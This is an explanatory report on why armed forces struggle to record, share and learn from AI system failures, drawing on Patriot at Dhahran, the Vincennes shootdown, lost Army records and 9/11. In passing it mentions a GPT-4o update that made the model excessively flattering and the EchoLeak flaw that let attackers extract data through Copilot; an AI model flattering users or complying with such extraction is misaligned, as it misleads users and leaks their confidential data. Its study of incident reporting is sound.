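# Institutional Barriers to Learning from Military AI Incidents

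## What is a military AI incident, and how does an armed force learn from one?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to pick out vehicles in drone video, search for mines, sort intelligence and help choose targets. When these systems fail, the failures are often hard to see. Unlike a jammed rifle, which stops firing, a faulty AI system usually keeps producing answers, and the wrong ones look much like the right ones. To find such failures, an armed force has to record what its systems did in real use and review those records, but large defence organisations often lose them, restrict access to them or never make them. Most of the public evidence is American, because the United States publishes audits of its Department of Defense (DOD), which also calls itself the Department of War.

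A military AI incident is an event in which a fielded AI system (one in use rather than in testing) causes unintended harm, could have caused harm but did not (a near miss), leaves its approved limits, or performs markedly worse than expected. This definition is close to the wording of a reporting scheme that a US House subcommittee proposed in May 2026, which the law firm Wiley summarised in *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026).

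To illustrate the definition, suppose an army buys an image classifier, software that labels each vehicle in video from a small drone as a tank, rocket launcher, military lorry or civilian vehicle. The manufacturer trained it mostly on pictures of green farmland, and the army tested it on similar terrain, where it mislabelled about 2 vehicles in 100. The brigade using it then moves to dry, pale scrubland, where farmers carry bundles of irrigation pipe on flatbed lorries. The classifier begins to label some of these lorries as rocket launchers, and its error rate rises to 12 in 100.

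If a crew fires on one of the lorries and kills the driver, that is an incident with harm. If the operator looks at the video, sees a farmer and overrules the label, that is a near miss. The rise from 2 errors to 12 is also an incident, even if nobody aims a weapon that week.

Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) compared the main definitions of an AI incident in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* and found that they differ on whether to count harm that almost happened. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, counts it. The European Union's AI Act counts only harm that has occurred. So does the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which classes potential harm separately as "hazards" in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*. Counting only actual harm makes sense for a law that attaches duties and penalties to an incident, but it suits learning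 badly. The same classifier failure led to both the lorry that the operator spared and the lorry that the crew destroyed, so an army that records only the second loses evidence about that failure.

DOD accepts this argument in other fields. Nana, Schleeter and colleagues (2025), who studied near-miss reporting for the department, suggest that analysing near misses may reveal precursors they share with mishaps. They consulted the people who run the services' existing reporting systems, which cover areas such as bird strikes, airdrop malfunctions and crane work. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI.

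An armed force can learn a great deal from a near miss. In 1979 the United States began retaliation measures after missile-warning computers reported a major Soviet nuclear attack. *Machine Failing*, an article on software and military accidents, attributes the false report to a coincidence in which data from a training tape entered the system just as a circuit in a ground station briefly failed. A definition of "incident" that requires harm would exclude this event.

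### Why testing before fielding cannot find every failure

Engineers can test most equipment under a few conditions and work out how it will perform under others. If a shell flies 20 kilometres on a cold day and slightly farther on a hot one, they can use physics to calculate its range on a mild one. Machine learning, the method behind most current AI, has no underlying theory of that kind. The Pentagon's research and engineering office, USD(R&E), concludes that where nobody can describe the limits within which a system performs, testers cannot safely infer its performance between or beyond the conditions they tested. The classifier's score over green farmland therefore shows only how well it works over green farmland. The army could have tested it over scrubland as well, and should have if it expected to fight there, but it could not have tested every combination of soil, season, light,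 dust, camera angle and local farming practice.

Opponents also cause errors on purpose. Once they notice that pipes on a lorry attract attention, they can use such lorries as decoys, or hide real launchers under whatever the classifier labels as harmless. Jack Shanahan, the Pentagon's first AI chief, warned in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics* that forces which rush AI into service will discover its faults in battle, where "the adversary always gets a vote".

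The software also changes. If the manufacturer releases an update to improve night-time labels, the daytime labels may change too, and the earlier test report will no longer describe the software in use.

Failures can also occur when soldiers use a system in ways its developers did not expect, and a test plan written by those developers is likely to miss the same uses. During the 1991 Gulf War, a Patriot air-defence battery failed to intercept a Scud missile that struck a US barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. Army investigators traced the failure to a timing error that grew while the computer ran. Technical specialists had discounted the possibility that crews would leave the computer on for long periods without a restart, but the crews did.

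DOD's responsible-AI toolkit, in Tradewind AI's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, advises programmes to monitor fielded systems continuously for drift, changes in operational context, and error, misuse and loss of skill among users. A National Academies committee on Air Force AI likewise argued for testing across a system's whole life, rather than in the separate phases that suit traditional weapons. Post-deployment monitoring, which means checking how a system behaves after it enters service, is therefore settled policy on paper, but it depends entirely on what units in the field record and pass on.

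### The chain from event to correction

Sidhu and colleagues divide the civilian version of this work into monitoring, reporting and analysis, and they note that collecting incident data does not by itself reduce risk. More people handle the work in an armed force, so it helps to divide it into smaller steps. A person or device records the event, and someone recognises it as a failure and reports it. The report reaches people who can compare it with others, and they find a cause. A fix then goes out to every unit, and someone checks that it worked. If any one of these steps fails, the scrubland classifier can stay in service with its error uncorrected.

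The drone's ground station has to save the video frame and label for every vehicle, because when the software assigns the labels, nobody can tell which are wrong. If the station overwrites its disk every two days, all that remains is an operator's memory that the software got a lorry wrong, and engineers cannot rerun the classifier without the frame.

Recognising the failure means checking the label against ground truth, meaning what was actually in the field. An operator who overrules a label has made that check, though she may attribute the error to the software's usual quirks. The failure is harder to recognise after a strike. If the drone's next pass shows only a burnt-out vehicle, an analyst may log one rocket launcher destroyed, and the failure is recorded as a success. Monitoring software does not catch every failure. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of incidents in generative-AI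 cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

An institution can also overlook a failure by defining failure too narrowly. When the destroyer USS John McCain hit an oil tanker near the Strait of Malacca in 2017 and ten sailors died, the Navy at first blamed the crew; later investigations pointed to problems with the ship's navigation software. *Machine Failing* attributes the Navy's first conclusion to the view that software fails only if it doesn't meet its written requirements. By that definition the scrubland classifier has not failed, because it still scores 98 out of 100 on the test it had to pass.

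Suppose the operator does recognise the problem. She tells the rest of her crew, who learn to ignore the launcher label on flatbed lorries. This is sensible and may well save lives that week, but nobody records it, so when another brigade takes over the sector, it inherits the classifier without the warning.

Suppose instead that she files a report. One mislabelled lorry could be chance, but a brigade two valleys away has seen four, and the air force runs the same classifier in a different product under another name. Someone has to see all these reports together, and the fewer that reach one place, the longer it takes to tell a fault from chance. That person also has to decide which reports belong together. Under a useful rule from *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026), two incidents share a failure mode if the same concrete measure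 would detect or prevent both. Retraining on pictures of pipe-carrying lorries would fix the errors in both valleys. It would not help the classifier detect launchers under camouflage netting, so missing those is a separate fault. Telling operators to be more careful does not count as a measure, because it would fit every incident and lump them all together.

The cause of an AI incident is hard to find, even with full access to the system. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes how an update in April 2025 made OpenAI's GPT-4o model excessively flattering. OpenAI had every log and document, but could only suggest that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have caused the problem together. For the classifier, the possible causes include the terrain, the June update, a new camera and a setting that one brigade changed. If an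 investigator wrongly blames the operators, the crews will be retrained and the classifier will keep mislabelling.

Knowing the cause of a failure and having a fix are not enough to prevent another one. At Dhahran, specialists understood the Patriot's timing error and had already written a patch, but they had not treated the upgrade as a priority. In the invented army, front-line brigades get a retrained classifier within a month, but a reserve unit keeps the old version until it too deploys to the scrubland, because its laptops seldom connect to a network.

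A fix can also have effects its makers did not intend. The retrained classifier no longer labels farm lorries as launchers, but it may now label some launchers as farm lorries, which is more dangerous for soldiers within the launchers' range. The army can find this out only by recording the new version in use and comparing its labels with ground truth, which means repeating the whole chain.

### What an incident record must hold

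An incident record combines the input, software version, output, operator's action and outcome of a single use, each of which provides information that the others do not.

| Item | In the example | What becomes impossible without it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The video frame, with time, place and camera | Rerunning the classifier on the same scene, or telling a bundle of pipes from dirt on the lens |
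| Software version and settings | The June version, at its standard sensitivity | Seeing whether an update introduced the fault, or grouping reports about the same version |
| Output | "Rocket launcher", 91% confidence | Showing whether the software or the operator made the mistake |
| Operator's action | Overruled the label after 40 seconds | Telling a near miss from a harmless error, or noticing that crews have begun to accept labels unread |
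| Outcome | A farm lorry, confirmed by a patrol | Counting errors at all, since right and wrong labels look alike |

In practice, the parts of an incident record may be scattered, with the video held by an intelligence unit, the version history by the manufacturer, the operator's decision in a chat log and the outcome in a patrol report. Unless a shared identifier links them, the army has the information but no incident record. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers store logs with timestamps, session identifiers, locations and the identity of each model or component, and that they keep a change log for every new version. The army also needs records of uneventful uses to calculate error rates, since twelve errors in a hundred labels is a much higher rate than twelve in ten thousand.

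Records of incidents involving AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own with tools such as a browser or a database, need to be longer. Ezell and colleagues add the agent's instructions, the material it read, the tools it called and the reasoning it wrote, though they caution that this written reasoning does not always match the process that produced the action.

How long to keep these records is harder to decide, because storage costs money and logs can expose private or secret information. Ezell and colleagues propose a default period for keeping complete logs, with longer retention where incidents are more likely or could be more severe. Their example is Anthropic, which at the time kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after it detected a breach of its rules. If the scrubland fault takes four months to surface, a 30-day rule will have deleted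 the records of the early cases, including those that would show when the fault began.

### Why outsiders cannot fill the gap

The public databases of AI incidents that civilian researchers have built cannot take the place of an armed force's own investigations. Ezell and colleagues point out that the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor draw their cases from news articles and hold none of the logs or system details that an investigator needs to find a cause. Even when a company discloses and repairs a flaw, outsiders may learn little about why it occurred. Ezell and colleagues give the example of EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant that let attackers extract confidential data. The public advisories describe what happened but omit the information needed to pinpoint how and why the assistant complied.

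Military entries are even less detailed. In OECD's *US Military AI Use Causes Civilian Casualties and Raises Global Security Risks* (2026), a summary marked as AI-generated combines mine detection in the Strait of Hormuz and a reported target-recognition error in Iran, with more than 160 civilian deaths, in a single entry, so a reader cannot establish what any AI system did. Another entry, OECD's *Pentagon Pushes for Battlefield AI Amid Calls for Safeguards* (2026), classes a press article about policy as a hazard, although it is not based on any event. Databases built from press reports depend on what journalists can see. If a system mislabels a lorry and nobody fires on it, the error will not make the news, and the brigade's own files may be the only place it could be recorded.

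Legal duties to report AI incidents also stop short of military use. Under *Article 73* of the EU AI Act, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, providers of high-risk AI systems must report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days and within 10 if someone has died. But Article 2, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 2 Scope*, exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, with or without modification. The exemption therefore covers a civilian product that an army adopts solely for such purposes. The Act's preamble justifies the exemption partly by the member states' responsibility for their own security and partly by the claim that public international law is the more appropriate framework for the use of lethal force. International law may well be the right framework for judging a strike, but it is not a system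 for collecting fault reports on software.

The civilian duty has barely begun, since the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start of the main rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and, for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, to August 2028. Even without the military exemption, the Act would not cover most of what happened in the scrubland, because a serious incident must already have caused death, serious injury or comparable harm. Neither the lorry that the operator recognised in time nor the rise from 2 errors in 100 to 12 would have to be reported.

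## Why are the records of operations so often not made or not kept?

A unit's own files can hold the only evidence of a software fault, if someone makes and keeps them. When a Scud killed 28 soldiers at Dhahran in February 1991, nobody was recording how the Patriot battery performed. The US Army already knew about the Patriot's timing error, but only because Israeli crews had attached recorders to their own Patriots.

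### The clock at Dhahran

Auditors from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress, went through the Patriot's code and traced the failure to the way the system kept time (*Patriot Missile Defense*, 1992).

The Army designed Patriot to defend Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about twice the speed of sound. It expected crews to move often and run the system for only a few hours in any one place. In the Gulf, the batteries mostly stayed in place, guarding airfields and ports against much faster missiles.

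When Patriot's radar picks up something that looks like a Scud, the software predicts where the object should appear next and processes only that portion of the radar beam, called the range gate. If the object appears inside the gate, the system treats it as a Scud and can fire. If the gate is in the wrong place, the system loses track of the missile.

The prediction depends on the missile's speed and on the time, and the time was slightly wrong. Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers. The computer had to convert that count into a number with a fractional part, and its registers (the small stores where it does arithmetic) were only 24 bits long. One tenth cannot be written exactly in binary, just as one third cannot be in decimal, so the conversion introduced a small error. GAO's published figures imply that it was just under a ten-millionth of a second per tick, so the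 total error grew for as long as the computer ran.

| Hours since last restart | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

These distances imply a missile travelling at about 2,000 metres a second. GAO's text gives the Scud's speed as Mach 5, or 3,750 miles an hour, which would make the last distance about 575 metres. The table is probably more accurate. In testimony on Patriot's overall performance, Richard Davis, GAO's director for Army issues, told Congress that Iraq's extended-range Scud flew at 6,500 to 7,200 feet per second, and the lower end of that range is about 2,000 metres a second (Davis 1992, *Operation Desert Storm*).

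Patriot could not track a Scud once its range gate had shifted by 50 percent, which took about 20 hours of continuous operation. Alpha Battery, which was guarding the air base at Dhahran, had been running for more than 100 hours.

Patriot had no built-in recorder, and US commanders decided against attaching portable ones because they believed the recorders might shut the system down unexpectedly. Israeli commanders did use them, and on 11 February the Patriot Project Office in Huntsville, Alabama, received Israeli data showing that the gate had shifted by 20 percent after eight hours. The shift grows in proportion to running time, so the Army could have calculated the 20-hour limit from that one figure. GAO found that officials had not made the calculation. They thought the Israeli experience was unusual and assumed that other crews did not run their systems for eight hours at a stretch.

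They corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February. On 21 February they warned users that "very long run times" could shift the gate, but did not say how long, because they presumed no crew would run a battery long enough to lose its targets. The Scud hit the barracks on 25 February. The corrected software reached Dhahran the next day, after the Army had arranged wartime air and ground transport.

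A restart took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero, so an instruction to restart every eight hours would have kept the gate close to its target. Nobody can say whether Alpha Battery would then have destroyed the Scud. The project office needed to know how American crews were using the weapon to write that instruction. Even a handwritten log of restart times from one battery in Saudi Arabia might have corrected its assumption.

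The commanders had a serious reason for refusing the recorders, because a battery that shuts down during a raid leaves everything beneath it undefended. Each of the six wartime software changes already took a battery out of action for an hour or two. GAO did not establish whether the recorders could cause a shutdown. The Israeli crews accepted the risk, and the US Army benefited from what they found.

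### What nobody could establish afterwards

The lack of recordings also left the Army unable to show how often Patriot had worked. In February 1992 the Army's Patriot project manager assessed that the system had succeeded against about 70 percent of the Scuds that threatened defended areas. Davis found that one of the two documents behind this figure was a spreadsheet that an Army office had compiled from telephone calls. In several cases, operators had reported destroying more warheads than Iraq had launched missiles. The officer responsible for the spreadsheet said he had meant it only to keep himself and his colleagues informed.

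The other document was a draft report from an Army laboratory. Its author counted a warhead as destroyed in the air unless someone had found damage on the ground, although some units had not looked for any. One engineer had done the fieldwork in 24 days, reaching each site days or weeks after the impact, often too late to find a crater or debris. A photograph that supposedly showed a disabled warhead was of a fuel tank.

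The Army then lowered its claimed success rates for Patriot from more than 80 percent to 70 percent in Saudi Arabia and from 50 to 40 percent in Israel, according to Time's *Was Gulf War Hardware Oversold*. A second audit that year, GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992), found strong evidence of a kill, such as Patriot fragments in a recovered Scud, in only about 9 percent of engagements, and weaker evidence in another 16 percent. The Army had not collected the data needed to tell whether Patriot missed the rest.

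Lewis and Postol (1993), in *Video Evidence on the Effectiveness of Patriot during the 1991 Gulf War*, noted that the US Army had used digital recorders in only 3 of roughly 47 Patriot engagements and had filmed none of them, so they measured miss distances from television news footage. Postol concluded from such footage that Patriot had destroyed no warheads. Experts whom GAO consulted replied that the videos were too poor and incomplete to show hits or misses reliably.

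Patriot's own computer records could not establish whether it had destroyed its targets either. Lewis and Postol cite the project's chief engineer, who told GAO that the system would log a kill even if a Patriot exploded at up to six times the required distance from its target, with little or no chance of destroying it. If an army kept every label from an AI classifier but never checked them against what was on the ground, its records would not show how often the classifier was right.

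### The airliner on the tapes

Three years before Dhahran, the US Navy had an accident in which the data survived. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner with about 290 people aboard, during a fight with Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. The ship's Aegis combat system recorded its radar tracks, aircraft transponder signals and the buttons operators pressed. The Navy had the tapes hand-delivered to a laboratory in Virginia, and specialists reconstructed the flight second by second.

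The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the data tapes from USS Vincennes with the crew's testimony. A console operator had reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, and three others on watch supported him. The tapes showed the airliner climbing steadily from take-off until the missiles hit it at 13,500 feet, inside its assigned corridor and transmitting a civilian code. Data from a nearby frigate, USS Sides, matched the tapes.

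The first official account had been wrong in the same way. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had described the plane as diving and outside its normal corridor. Fogarty signed his report 25 days after the shootdown. Without the tapes, he would have had several witnesses who agreed that the plane was descending when it was not.

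The tapes did not show why they believed it. The testimony differed so much from the data that Fogarty sent for a psychiatrist and a physiologist. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the most likely explanation was stress and a tendency, in people who expect an attack, to reject data that do not fit. Crowe wrote that the investigation had not satisfactorily reconciled the testimony with the data.

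Thirty years later, Cox (2018), the director of the Navy's history office, offered a more mechanical explanation in *The Fog of War*. According to Cox, the computer had begun to track the airliner under a different number and had given its old one to a US Navy jet that was descending towards an aircraft carrier. When the captain asked about the old number, he received correct information about the jet, not the airliner. Crist's explanation would mainly call for changing how the Navy trains crews for stress, while Cox's would call for changing how the software reuses numbers. An investigator of an AI system must also choose between such explanations, and needs to know what the operator asked for and what the screen displayed.

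Aegis was already recording before anyone knew there would be something to investigate, and the Navy secured the tapes because so many people had died. Neither condition holds for a failure like Patriot's clock error in its first twenty hours, when the range gate was drifting but crews could still track their targets. If recording or preservation starts only after a known accident, the records won't capture these early signs.

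### Records that units made and then lost

The US Army lost large numbers of written records in Iraq and Afghanistan. ProPublica's *Lost to History*, a 2012 investigation with The Seattle Times, drew on the Army's own inventories. Starting in 2007, Army historians went from base to base asking units what they had kept. At least 15 brigades that had served in Iraq between 2003 and 2008 had no field records on hand, and neither did at least five that had served in Afghanistan. Another 62 units from Iraq and 10 from Afghanistan had too few for an adequate history. Field records include intelligence reports, battle-damage reports and after-action reports, in which a unit describes an operation and the problems it had.

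The inventories probably overstate the permanent loss, since one brigade handed over its 2007 records after the search. But ProPublica later reported that the Secretary of the Army had conceded to Congress that gaps existed, and that nearly all the records of the 82nd Airborne Division were missing.

Records were lost even though Deputy Secretary of Defense Paul Wolfowitz had told the services in March 2003 to keep all records of the Iraq war. The Army also had a central electronic records system, which it had created after a similar failure in the 1991 Gulf War, but by late October 2005 the system had received no documents from Iraq or Afghanistan. The Army's top records manager told ProPublica that nobody required units to send in records, and that his agency stored only what they sent.

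Commands also disagreed about who was responsible for records. An archivist who inspected the Baghdad headquarters in 2010 said that the Army considered after-action reports the responsibility of US Central Command, which ran the war, while Central Command considered them the Army's. Staff at the headquarters knew about the files they had recently created but little about their predecessors' files. A computer crash in 2008, which the inspectors called "catastrophic", had destroyed an unknown amount of records.

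Some units erased their records deliberately. According to an Army presentation, V Corps, which oversaw the Army's units in Iraq in 2005, ordered them to wipe or destroy their hard drives before going home. In 2009, a year after the Army issued new guidelines to protect records, a Washington National Guard brigade received orders to erase its drives too. The drives held classified material, and the brigade's spokesman said that the soldiers "were not allowed to take it out of theater". The soldiers were also handing the computers over to other troops, so the only option left was to delete everything.

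Many of the missing reports may never have been written. The Army had cut its number of clerks by the 1991 Gulf War, leaving officers to keep the records themselves. Christopher DeLara, a veteran who spent five years proving to the government that he had been in combat, told ProPublica that nobody in his unit had filled out after-action reports. Even well-kept Army staff journals are meant for events and normally leave out routine matters (Soyka and Wilczek, 2014, *Documenting the American Military Experience in the Iraq and Afghanistan Wars*). That suits a history of battles, but an army also needs records of uneventful uses to calculate an AI system's error rate.

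Missing records had already hampered an Army investigation after the 1991 Gulf War. When veterans began to report unexplained illnesses, the Army looked for a pattern by asking which units they had served in, where those units had been and what they had been doing. It could not answer these questions, and spent years and millions of dollars reconstructing troop locations. An engineer looking for the cause of a classifier's errors would ask much the same questions. The problem may be continuing in another kind of archive. In September 2025 the National Archives (2025) wrote to the Air Force about a still unproven allegation that historical studies by the Air Force's former Strategic Air Command are missing.

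### Is there too much data to keep?

The evidence from these wars suggests that armed forces have more difficulty indexing records than storing them. ProPublica estimated that a brigade of 4,000 soldiers produced about 500 gigabytes of field records in a year, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. Central Command received 46 terabytes of data from Iraq in March 2011, according to Soyka and Wilczek, and the Army's historians had gathered 92 terabytes from the two wars. Nearly a year after US forces left Iraq, Central Command was still indexing the Iraq data and could not yet say what it contained.

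Video takes up far more room. If the brigade with the lorry classifier flew 20 drones for six hours a day, each recording video at 5 megabits a second, it would collect 270 gigabytes a day. In two days it would collect more than a brigade in Iraq wrote in a year. One day's video would take 25 days to send over a radio link of 1 megabit a second.

The brigade doesn't need all of it, however. If the classifier labels 5,000 vehicles a day and the ground station saves one compressed 200-kilobyte image of each, the total is 1 gigabyte, which the same link can carry in a little over two hours. But the ground station wouldn't save images of launchers that the classifier failed to notice, so the record would contain false alarms but no misses. Adding a random sample of unlabelled frames would catch some of the misses with little extra data.

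Data that the link cannot carry stays on the brigade's disks until the brigade goes home. In Iraq, some units wiped their drives at that point.

### Deletion that the rules require

Sometimes a law or regulation requires an armed force to destroy data it has collected. In October 1999 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff told US Special Operations Command to plan a campaign against international terrorist organisations, beginning with al-Qaeda. The project, Able Danger, searched government databases and the web for links between people. An Army intelligence unit at Fort Belvoir, Virginia, gathered the first data. In April or May 2000 one of the unit's branch chiefs, Mr Kleinsmith, deleted about 2.5 terabytes of data, along with his preliminary analysis.

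Kleinsmith was complying with a 1982 DOD regulation. It allowed an intelligence unit that incidentally collected information on US citizens, permanent residents or American organisations to hold it for up to 90 days, solely to decide whether it had grounds to keep it permanently. His unit's legal adviser reminded him of the limit, and he read the Army's rules himself before working out the deadline. He later said that he could always collect the data again, but was upset to lose the analysis.

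The officers involved had reason to be careful. A few months earlier, the same unit had run a similar search for foreign spies, and its charts appeared to link Americans to foreign sources. Nobody had checked the links, and Congress obtained the material by subpoena. The general in charge told investigators that some of the links "probably weren't right".

Able Danger became a public controversy in 2005, when Lieutenant Colonel Anthony Shaffer, an Army reservist, said that the team had identified Mohammed Atta, one of the hijackers of 11 September 2001, before the attacks, and that officials had stopped it from telling the FBI. The Department of Defense Office of the Inspector General investigated. *Alleged Misconduct by Senior DoD Officials Concerning the Able Danger Program* (2006) confirmed the deletion at Fort Belvoir and another at a contractor's site in Texas, and concluded that both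 had followed the rules. It did not substantiate either of Shaffer's claims.

Four witnesses remembered a chart that showed Atta, but their accounts differed and some changed between interviews. The investigators concluded that the witnesses were recalling a contractor's 1999 chart, which showed 53 other terrorists. They acknowledged that the team might have seen Atta's name or photograph among thousands of items without anyone identifying him as a threat.

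One surviving record helped the investigators a good deal. When the team left Texas, it printed and kept a list of everyone it had searched for, and Atta was not on it. The data and Kleinsmith's analysis from the work at Fort Belvoir were gone. Nothing in the investigation suggests that those files contained a warning, but the investigators could not check and had to rely more heavily on witnesses' memories.

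### Which reasons still apply to AI systems

The fear that a recorder will disrupt a weapon is much less justified for new systems. A classifier's inputs and outputs are already digital, and designers can have a separate process copy them so that the classifier keeps running if the copying fails. They have to plan for this from the start and test the system with recording switched on. The fear is more justified when an army adds AI to an older weapon whose computer has no spare capacity, as was the case with Patriot. It also applies to small drones, because extra storage adds weight and uses power needed for flight.

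Secrecy is a harder problem, and AI makes some of it worse. An opponent who captured a store of frames and labels could see which loads the classifier mistakes for launchers and build decoys to match. Encryption helps, because a drone can carry a key that encrypts data but cannot decrypt it, so a wreck reveals very little. Encryption would not have saved the National Guard brigade's records, however. Its soldiers were not allowed to take classified files home, and they had no approved way to send a copy before they wiped the drives. An army can provide one for AI records now, with existing technology.

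The 1982 privacy regulation protected Americans, so it would seldom have applied to drone video of foreign scrubland. It would have mattered much more to an AI tool that sorts intelligence in bulk, as Able Danger's software did. DOD replaced those procedures in 2016 and now generally gives intelligence units up to five years to decide whether to keep such material, which would be long enough to find most faults.

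Where a short retention limit does apply, a unit can delete the personal content and keep the software version, the label and the operator's action. Engineers could still count how often operators overruled each version, but they could not rerun the software on the original input. Some conflict between privacy and learning is therefore unavoidable. Even a short record like the Able Danger team's list raises a smaller version of the problem, because it contains names.

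The main expense of keeping records used to be storage and is now labour. In 2007 the Army's records agency had too few staff to search its own files and had to borrow historians. AI can now do much of the sorting and indexing that occupied Central Command for months. But it can't confirm from a saved frame alone what was on a lorry, so an army may still have to send a patrol to check.

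## What did the 9/11 Commission find about why agencies did not share information?

An army can keep complete records of its AI failures and still not learn from them, because the people who could spot a pattern may never see the records. The fullest public account of how this happens comes from counterterrorism. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress set up the National Commission on Terrorist Attacks Upon the United States, known as the 9/11 Commission. It could subpoena documents, and it interviewed officials from junior analysts to the President. The Able Danger data were gone by the time anyone asked for them, but most of the records the Commission needed still existed, so it could trace who had read which cable and when.

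### Two men the CIA knew about

In late 1999 the National Security Agency (NSA), the part of DOD that intercepts foreign communications, analysed messages linked to men called Khalid, Nawaf and Salem. Officials suspected the first two belonged to "an operational cadre". In January 2000 the CIA identified Khalid as Khalid al-Mihdhar, learned that he held a US visa and had him watched at a meeting in Kuala Lumpur.

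Nobody identified Nawaf, although the government already had the information to do so. According to *Foresight—and Hindsight* (2004), a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's final report, the NSA's own database would have shown that he was probably Nawaf al-Hazmi, an old friend of Khalid. The State Department would then have found that he, like Khalid, had a US visa, issued in the same city on almost the same day. The NSA saw itself as a service for agencies such as the CIA and did not research identities unless one of them asked, which none did.

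The men flew on to Bangkok, and the CIA's officers there received the warning too late to follow them. On 14 January the head of the CIA's al-Qaeda unit told his superiors that officials were still tracking the group. Hazmi and Mihdhar landed in Los Angeles the next day. In March, officers in Bangkok sent a cable reporting Hazmi's full name and his flight to Los Angeles. Several people in the unit opened it, but the officer who had handled the case had moved on to other work, and nobody acted on it.

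Mihdhar went back to Yemen in June 2000, which gave the government a second chance to stop him at the border. The 9/11 Commission's chapter *The System Was Blinking Red* covers what officials knew over the next 15 months.

| Date | What someone knew | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| January 2001 | A source recognised Khallad, a planner of the bombing of the destroyer USS Cole, in a photograph from Kuala Lumpur, which linked him to Mihdhar | The CIA recorded this in internal reports that the FBI's Cole investigators could not read |
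| May 2001 | A CIA official on loan to the FBI and a colleague at the CIA reread the cables about the visa and the Los Angeles flight | Neither told the FBI |
| 11 June 2001 | A CIA analyst who knew about both met the FBI's Cole agents in New York, who asked why someone had taken the photographs | He volunteered nothing, and later said he had no authority to answer FBI questions about CIA information |
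| 13 June to 4 July 2001 | Mihdhar obtained a new US visa and flew to New York | Nobody was looking for him |
| 21 to 24 August 2001 | An FBI analyst on loan to the CIA found the cable of March 2000 | Both men went on the State Department's terrorist watchlist on 24 August |
| 28 August 2001 | FBI headquarters asked its New York office to find Mihdhar | Headquarters marked the request "Routine", which allowed 30 days, and the job went to an agent who had never handled a counterterrorism lead |

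The two men went on the watchlist 19 months after they first landed in the United States and 18 days before they helped hijack the airliner that hit the Pentagon. The Commission listed ten missed opportunities to disrupt the plot, seven of which concern these two men.

Few of the people involved withheld information out of rivalry. The source who identified Khallad worked for both the CIA and the FBI, but he spoke almost no English, and the CIA officer at the interviews usually had no time to translate for the FBI agent, who was a friend. The analyst who finally found the cable was reviewing the file in her free time because the CIA official on loan to the FBI had asked her to on a hunch.

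Other clues reached people who did not know how to act on them. In July 2001 an FBI agent in Phoenix, Arizona, wrote to headquarters about how many people of interest to investigators were attending flight schools, and suggested that Osama bin Laden might be sending them. The managers named on the memo did not see it until after the attacks. In August immigration officers in Minnesota arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, who had little knowledge of flying but wanted to learn to "take off and land" a Boeing 747. The FBI's case agent there suspected a planned hijacking, but headquarters left that suspicion out of the case summary it sent to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and other agencies. The director of the CIA heard about the arrest on 23 August, but the acting director of the FBI did not hear about it until 11 September.

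A third set of reports went unconnected because they used different names for Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who organised the attacks. In the spring the CIA was trying to identify a plotter it knew only as "Mukhtar". In June it received a report that a man called "Khaled", whom it took to be Mohammed, was recruiting people to go to the United States. On 28 August a cable arrived saying that Mohammed's nickname was Mukhtar, but nobody connected it with the earlier reports.

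### Why officials held back

The 9/11 Commission put much of the blame on the "need to know" rule, under which officials can see secret material only after showing that their work requires it. The rule works only if someone can tell in advance who will need a piece of information. The FBI agents in New York could not have asked for the cable about Hazmi's flight, because they did not know about either.

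Penalties made the rule stricter in practice. Officials could face criminal, civil or administrative sanctions for sharing too much but none for sharing too little, and nobody had to bear the long-term consequences of classifying too much. A cautious official would therefore withhold anything doubtful, even with no wish to protect an agency's territory. Inside DOD, papers about al-Qaeda arrived in a red ziplock package, and a senior officer on the Joint Staff told the Commission that many generals and admirals never had the clearance to read them.

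The best-known obstacle was "the wall" between intelligence and criminal investigations. The 9/11 Commission's *Counterterrorism Evolves* describes how it grew. A 1978 law let the FBI obtain special warrants to watch foreign agents, and the courts held that gathering intelligence had to be the "primary purpose" of this surveillance. Justice Department lawyers worried that a judge might throw out evidence if prosecutors appeared to be directing it. In 1995 Attorney General Janet Reno issued procedures that regulated how intelligence reached prosecutors but required the FBI to share it.

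Officials soon applied rules much stricter than the 1995 procedures. The office that took warrant requests to the court made itself the only channel to prosecutors, and threatened to stop presenting the FBI's requests if it could not control what information prosecutors received. The FBI's deputy director told agents that sharing too much could be a career stopper. Agents came to believe that they could not share anything from these warrants with colleagues on criminal cases, and eventually that they could not share any intelligence with them. Reviews in 1999, 2000 and 2001 each found that people were routinely ignoring the intent of the procedures.

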